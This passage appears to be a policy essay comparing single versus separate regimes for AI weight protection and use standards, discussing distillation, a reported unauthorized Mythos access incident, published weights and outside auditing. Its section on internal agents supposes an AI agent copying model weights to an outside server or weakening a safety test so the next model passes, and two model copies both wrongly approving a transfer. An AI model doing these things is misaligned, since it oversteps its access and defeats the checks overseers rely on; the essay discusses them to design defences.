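Use standards should cover distillation, because the people who watch customer accounts are the only ones likely to notice it. But the harm is closer to what weight protection is supposed to prevent, since a rival gains part of what it would have gained by stealing the weights. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, a standard for protecting weights, already crosses this line. It lists a model's outputs among the assets to protect, because someone could use them to distil or reverse engineer the model. Its protections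 can keep outputs inside an isolated network that has no outside customers, but a company that sells answers has to decide who may buy them and how many, which is a matter for a use standard.

### The Mythos Preview incident

In April 2026 Anthropic announced it would give a limited group of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered powerful enough to enable dangerous cyberattacks. A few people in a private online forum got access the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which relied on documents and one unnamed person.

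One member of the group that gained access to Mythos worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's (2026) Fortune article, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*. The group used that person's access and guessed the model's location with the help of information hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. It kept using Mythos, but reportedly not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's systems and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

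The reports describe people using the model, not copying its weights. A weight protection regime judged only by whether the weights had leaked would have counted as a success, even though an important misuse protection, limiting Mythos to selected companies, had failed.

Access lists get weaker as they get longer. Anthropic had chosen about 40 companies, and David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at those companies probably had access. Suppose 2,000 people do, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting in an outsider (an invented figure). The chance that at least one of them does so is

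**1 − 0.999<sup>2,000</sup> = about 86 per cent.**

With 40 people instead of 2,000, it would be about 4 per cent. Lindner also inferred that if a random online group could get in, China must already have done so. That is plausible, but he offered no evidence that China had got in.

This kind of incident should also fall under use standards, because the loss is unauthorized use and the provider can respond by closing the access and checking what the group asked the model to do. Prevention depends more on methods from weight protection, such as vetting contractors and giving each person only the access they need. If use standards covered only paying customers and the content of their requests, they would not apply to a contractor's friends.

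### AI agents inside the developer

Developers use AI agents to write code and run experiments. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) call this internal deployment, meaning that only the system's developer can use it. They wrote that there appeared to be no rules for it. Some companies have since adopted a few, including Google DeepMind, whose framework covers high-risk internal use.

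An AI agent is a user, because it takes instructions and carries them out on the company's computers. It may also be an insider with passwords, access to secret code and permission to start training runs. Some internal models lack the protections in the models customers use. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of AI companies, lists "helpful-only" models, which have no built-in protections and which staff use for testing, and models that researchers deliberately trained to behave badly. The essay treats theft by outsiders and misconduct by an internal model as parts of the same security problem.

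Suppose an agent has permission to read saved copies of a model because it is helping to speed up training. If it sends one to an outside server, it has stolen weights, and a bandwidth limit might stop it. If it instead weakens a safety test so that the next model will pass, it sends no weights out. Thiergart and colleagues count both self-copying and sabotage of research as insider threats, and expect the defences to overlap substantially with those against foreign states. That is more convincing for copying than for sabotage, because an agent could sabotage research through work it has permission to do, so someone would have to check the work itself.

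The rule that two people must approve sensitive operations also needs to change for agents. Two copies of the same model may share a flaw and both wrongly approve a transfer, much as three generators in one basement can fail in the same flood. At least one approval should come from a person or a different system.

Stix and colleagues recommend rules on who may use an advanced internal model and for what, with stricter limits on more sensitive access. They also propose a team and a board to oversee internal use, and want companies to share information about these systems with selected government agencies. Their proposals would cover both users and oversight in one framework.

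The weight protection regime should have primary responsibility for agents. It already limits what insiders can access and records what they do, and an agent that copied out its own weights would cause an irreversible loss. But rules on internal use still have to cover the instructions that employees give an agent, and someone has to check its finished work. Ordinary misuse protections would not do this, because they are designed to detect customers who want something harmful, and an agent might cause harm while working on a task that nobody objects to.

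### Published weights

In 2026 Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Anyone with a suitable rack of AI chips can run it and charge others for access, with few restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Moonshot AI releases weights for Kimi-K3*. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that K3 generally scored above GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 but below Claude Fable 5 on Moonshot's own tests.

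The American agencies allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train K3. If so, some of the abilities that Moonshot accessed through an account, which Anthropic could have closed, are now in K3's weights, which nobody can recall. Anthropic expects models built this way to lose many of the original's misuse protections. The allegation does not establish how much of K3's performance came from Fable 5, and Moonshot also had other data sources and its own engineers.

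Neither regime covers the publication of model weights well. Weight protection stops people from copying weights against the owner's wishes, but an owner who publishes weights wants them copied. Use standards need a provider to carry them out, and many people who download the model will run it privately, without a provider. Companies that host the model for others could still apply filters, but an abuser could avoid those companies.

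Nuclear rules do not leave this decision to the owner, because exports of nuclear material to countries without nuclear weapons must come under safeguards. A comparable rule for AI would require a decision before publication, based on what abusers could do with the model and whether they could already download something equally capable. Assessing the potential for abuse requires people who understand misuse, while the availability of equally capable models determines whether keeping the weights secret would still achieve anything. Whichever regime was formally responsible for the decision would therefore need advice from the other.

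### Three arrangements for one distillation case

A single regime would put weights and use under the same rules and overseer. Two independent regimes would each have their own rules and overseer, with no duties to each other. A compromise would keep two regimes but give them shared duties where their work overlaps, as supporters of the "3S" approach want for nuclear plants.

Suppose 500 of a provider's accounts keep asking for worked solutions to hard programming problems. The answers are harmless, but a rival is collecting them to train a model. The table shows how each arrangement might deal with this.

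| Step | One regime | Two independent regimes | Two regimes with shared duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Staff look for harmful requests and for copying | Use staff may look only for harmful requests | Use rules also require checks for copying |
| Working out who did it and what they gained | One team can combine account records with knowledge of the model | Weight staff may never see the account records | Use staff must send the records to weight staff by a deadline |
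| Responsibility | One overseer answers for any failure | Each overseer can say the case belongs to the other | The use overseer leads, and the weight overseer must help |
| Response | One decision on bans, answers and warnings | Possibly two conflicting instructions | A joint decision, with a named official to settle disputes |

Two independent regimes have the most trouble at the start. While a rival distilled a model, the use overseer could correctly report that the model gave no dangerous answers, and the weight overseer could correctly report that no weights had left, so neither would see a reason to intervene. Lawmakers could fix this by assigning distillation to one of them, but the next threat that crossed the line between weights and use might again be covered by neither.

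The response can also bring the two aims into conflict. The September advisory recommends that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful for training. This protects the model's abilities from being copied, but wrongly suspected customers could get worse answers without knowing it.

How often this happened would depend on how accurately the provider identified distillers. Suppose it has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others (all figures except the 24,000 are invented). It would flag 21,600 distillers and about 99,800 ordinary customers, so more than four in five of the altered accounts would belong to ordinary customers. A weight overseer might accept that, but a use overseer responsible for reliable answers probably should not. Anthropic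 says it is developing countermeasures that don't degrade the service for legitimate customers, which would reduce the conflict if they work.

A single regime can settle this kind of dispute fastest and is less likely to leave a case with no one responsible. Anthropic managed its response within one company and detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. But a single overseer may give more attention to whichever threat it understands better. Its staff might be experts in stopping hackers and see customer accounts as a minor matter, or the reverse.

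The best argument for independent regimes is that neither can sacrifice the other's work to save money or meet a deadline. Each can hire its own specialists, and the one protecting weights can keep its secrets within a small group. Separation would work well for ordinary theft and misuse, which need little coordination, but it works poorly for distillation.

Shared duties keep both groups of specialists and close the known gaps, but they work only if someone enforces them. A duty to share information about distillation should specify who receives the information, how soon, and what they may do with it, to avoid repeating what happened after the American briefings to Japan's nuclear regulator. It should also specify who decides when the two regimes disagree about altered answers.

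None of these arrangements works if it covers only one company, because distillers spread their requests across several providers and cloud services. Google reported a separate campaign of 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, according to Lawfare, an American publication on national security law. Anthropic shares technical signs of distillation with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, and says no company can solve the problem alone. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that in April 2026 the White House planned to share information with American AI companies and help them coordinate. Lawfare doubted that the plan would worry Chinese developers.

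The doubts seem justified so far. By mid-2026, Z.AI had collected billions of tokens of output from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, according to the advisory as reported in *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (Pogorelec, 2026). Those models came out after Anthropic's February report, so distillation of American models continued despite the publicity. This doesn't show how much more distillation there would have been without information sharing.

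An American overseer of either kind could also do little to a developer in China. It could require American providers and cloud companies to check their customers, but punishing the distiller would take trade measures or an agreement between governments. Chip controls are one possibility, but Reuters suggests that distillation could undercut them by giving Chinese developers another way to build capable models. Anthropic, which supports chip controls and competes with those developers, argues that distillation makes the controls more useful because distilling at scale also requires advanced chips.

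### Who should check the guard?

Nuclear safeguards have to be separate from physical protection because a government cannot credibly verify its own conduct. An AI developer is in a similar position because it guards the weights, sells access to the model and tells the public how well it does both.

Separating developers from their overseers would address this problem, because someone outside the company would check what it reported. One outside overseer could check both how the company protects its weights and how it controls their use. Giving weights and use separate rules would not solve the problem, because the same executives would still be responsible for following both sets.

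The Mythos incident shows why this would be useful. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the unauthorized users had affected its core systems. That may well be true, but readers had to rely on the company's word. Self-certification under the SL5 draft has the same weakness.

Outside verification could also help a developer that is telling the truth. The case against the Chinese companies depends heavily on account records held by American companies, which would benefit from restrictions on their rivals. Anthropic says industry partners confirmed some of its findings. If an independent body could examine the records and publish a conclusion without revealing customers' data, China would find the accusations harder to dismiss as smears.

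The guard argument still gives some reason to divide weights from use. A provider earns money from distillers until it catches them, and the American agencies say that Chinese developers buy premium subscriptions in bulk. A sales manager with a revenue target may not want to ask why a customer is so keen. Security staff who report to a separate weight overseer would have less reason to ignore suspicious customers. Similarly, a team that depends on AI agents to meet a deadline should not decide alone what those agents may access.

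This is a good reason to separate the people who check access from those who profit from it. But it applies equally to ordinary misuse, since a filter that blocks dangerous requests can also turn away paying customers. It therefore supports independent checkers for both weights and use, not separate regimes for them. Differences in expertise and the need for secrecy are better reasons for separate regimes, and they have little to do with whether guards can verify their own work.

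An outside overseer would create its own risks. If its staff could read secret code and customer records, they would become another group of insiders to vet. The overseer could also grow too close to the companies, as Japan's nuclear regulator did before Fukushima. Both risks are reasons to limit what its staff can take away and to have someone else review their work. For example, inspectors could examine account records at a company's offices and test its defences without keeping a copy of the weights.
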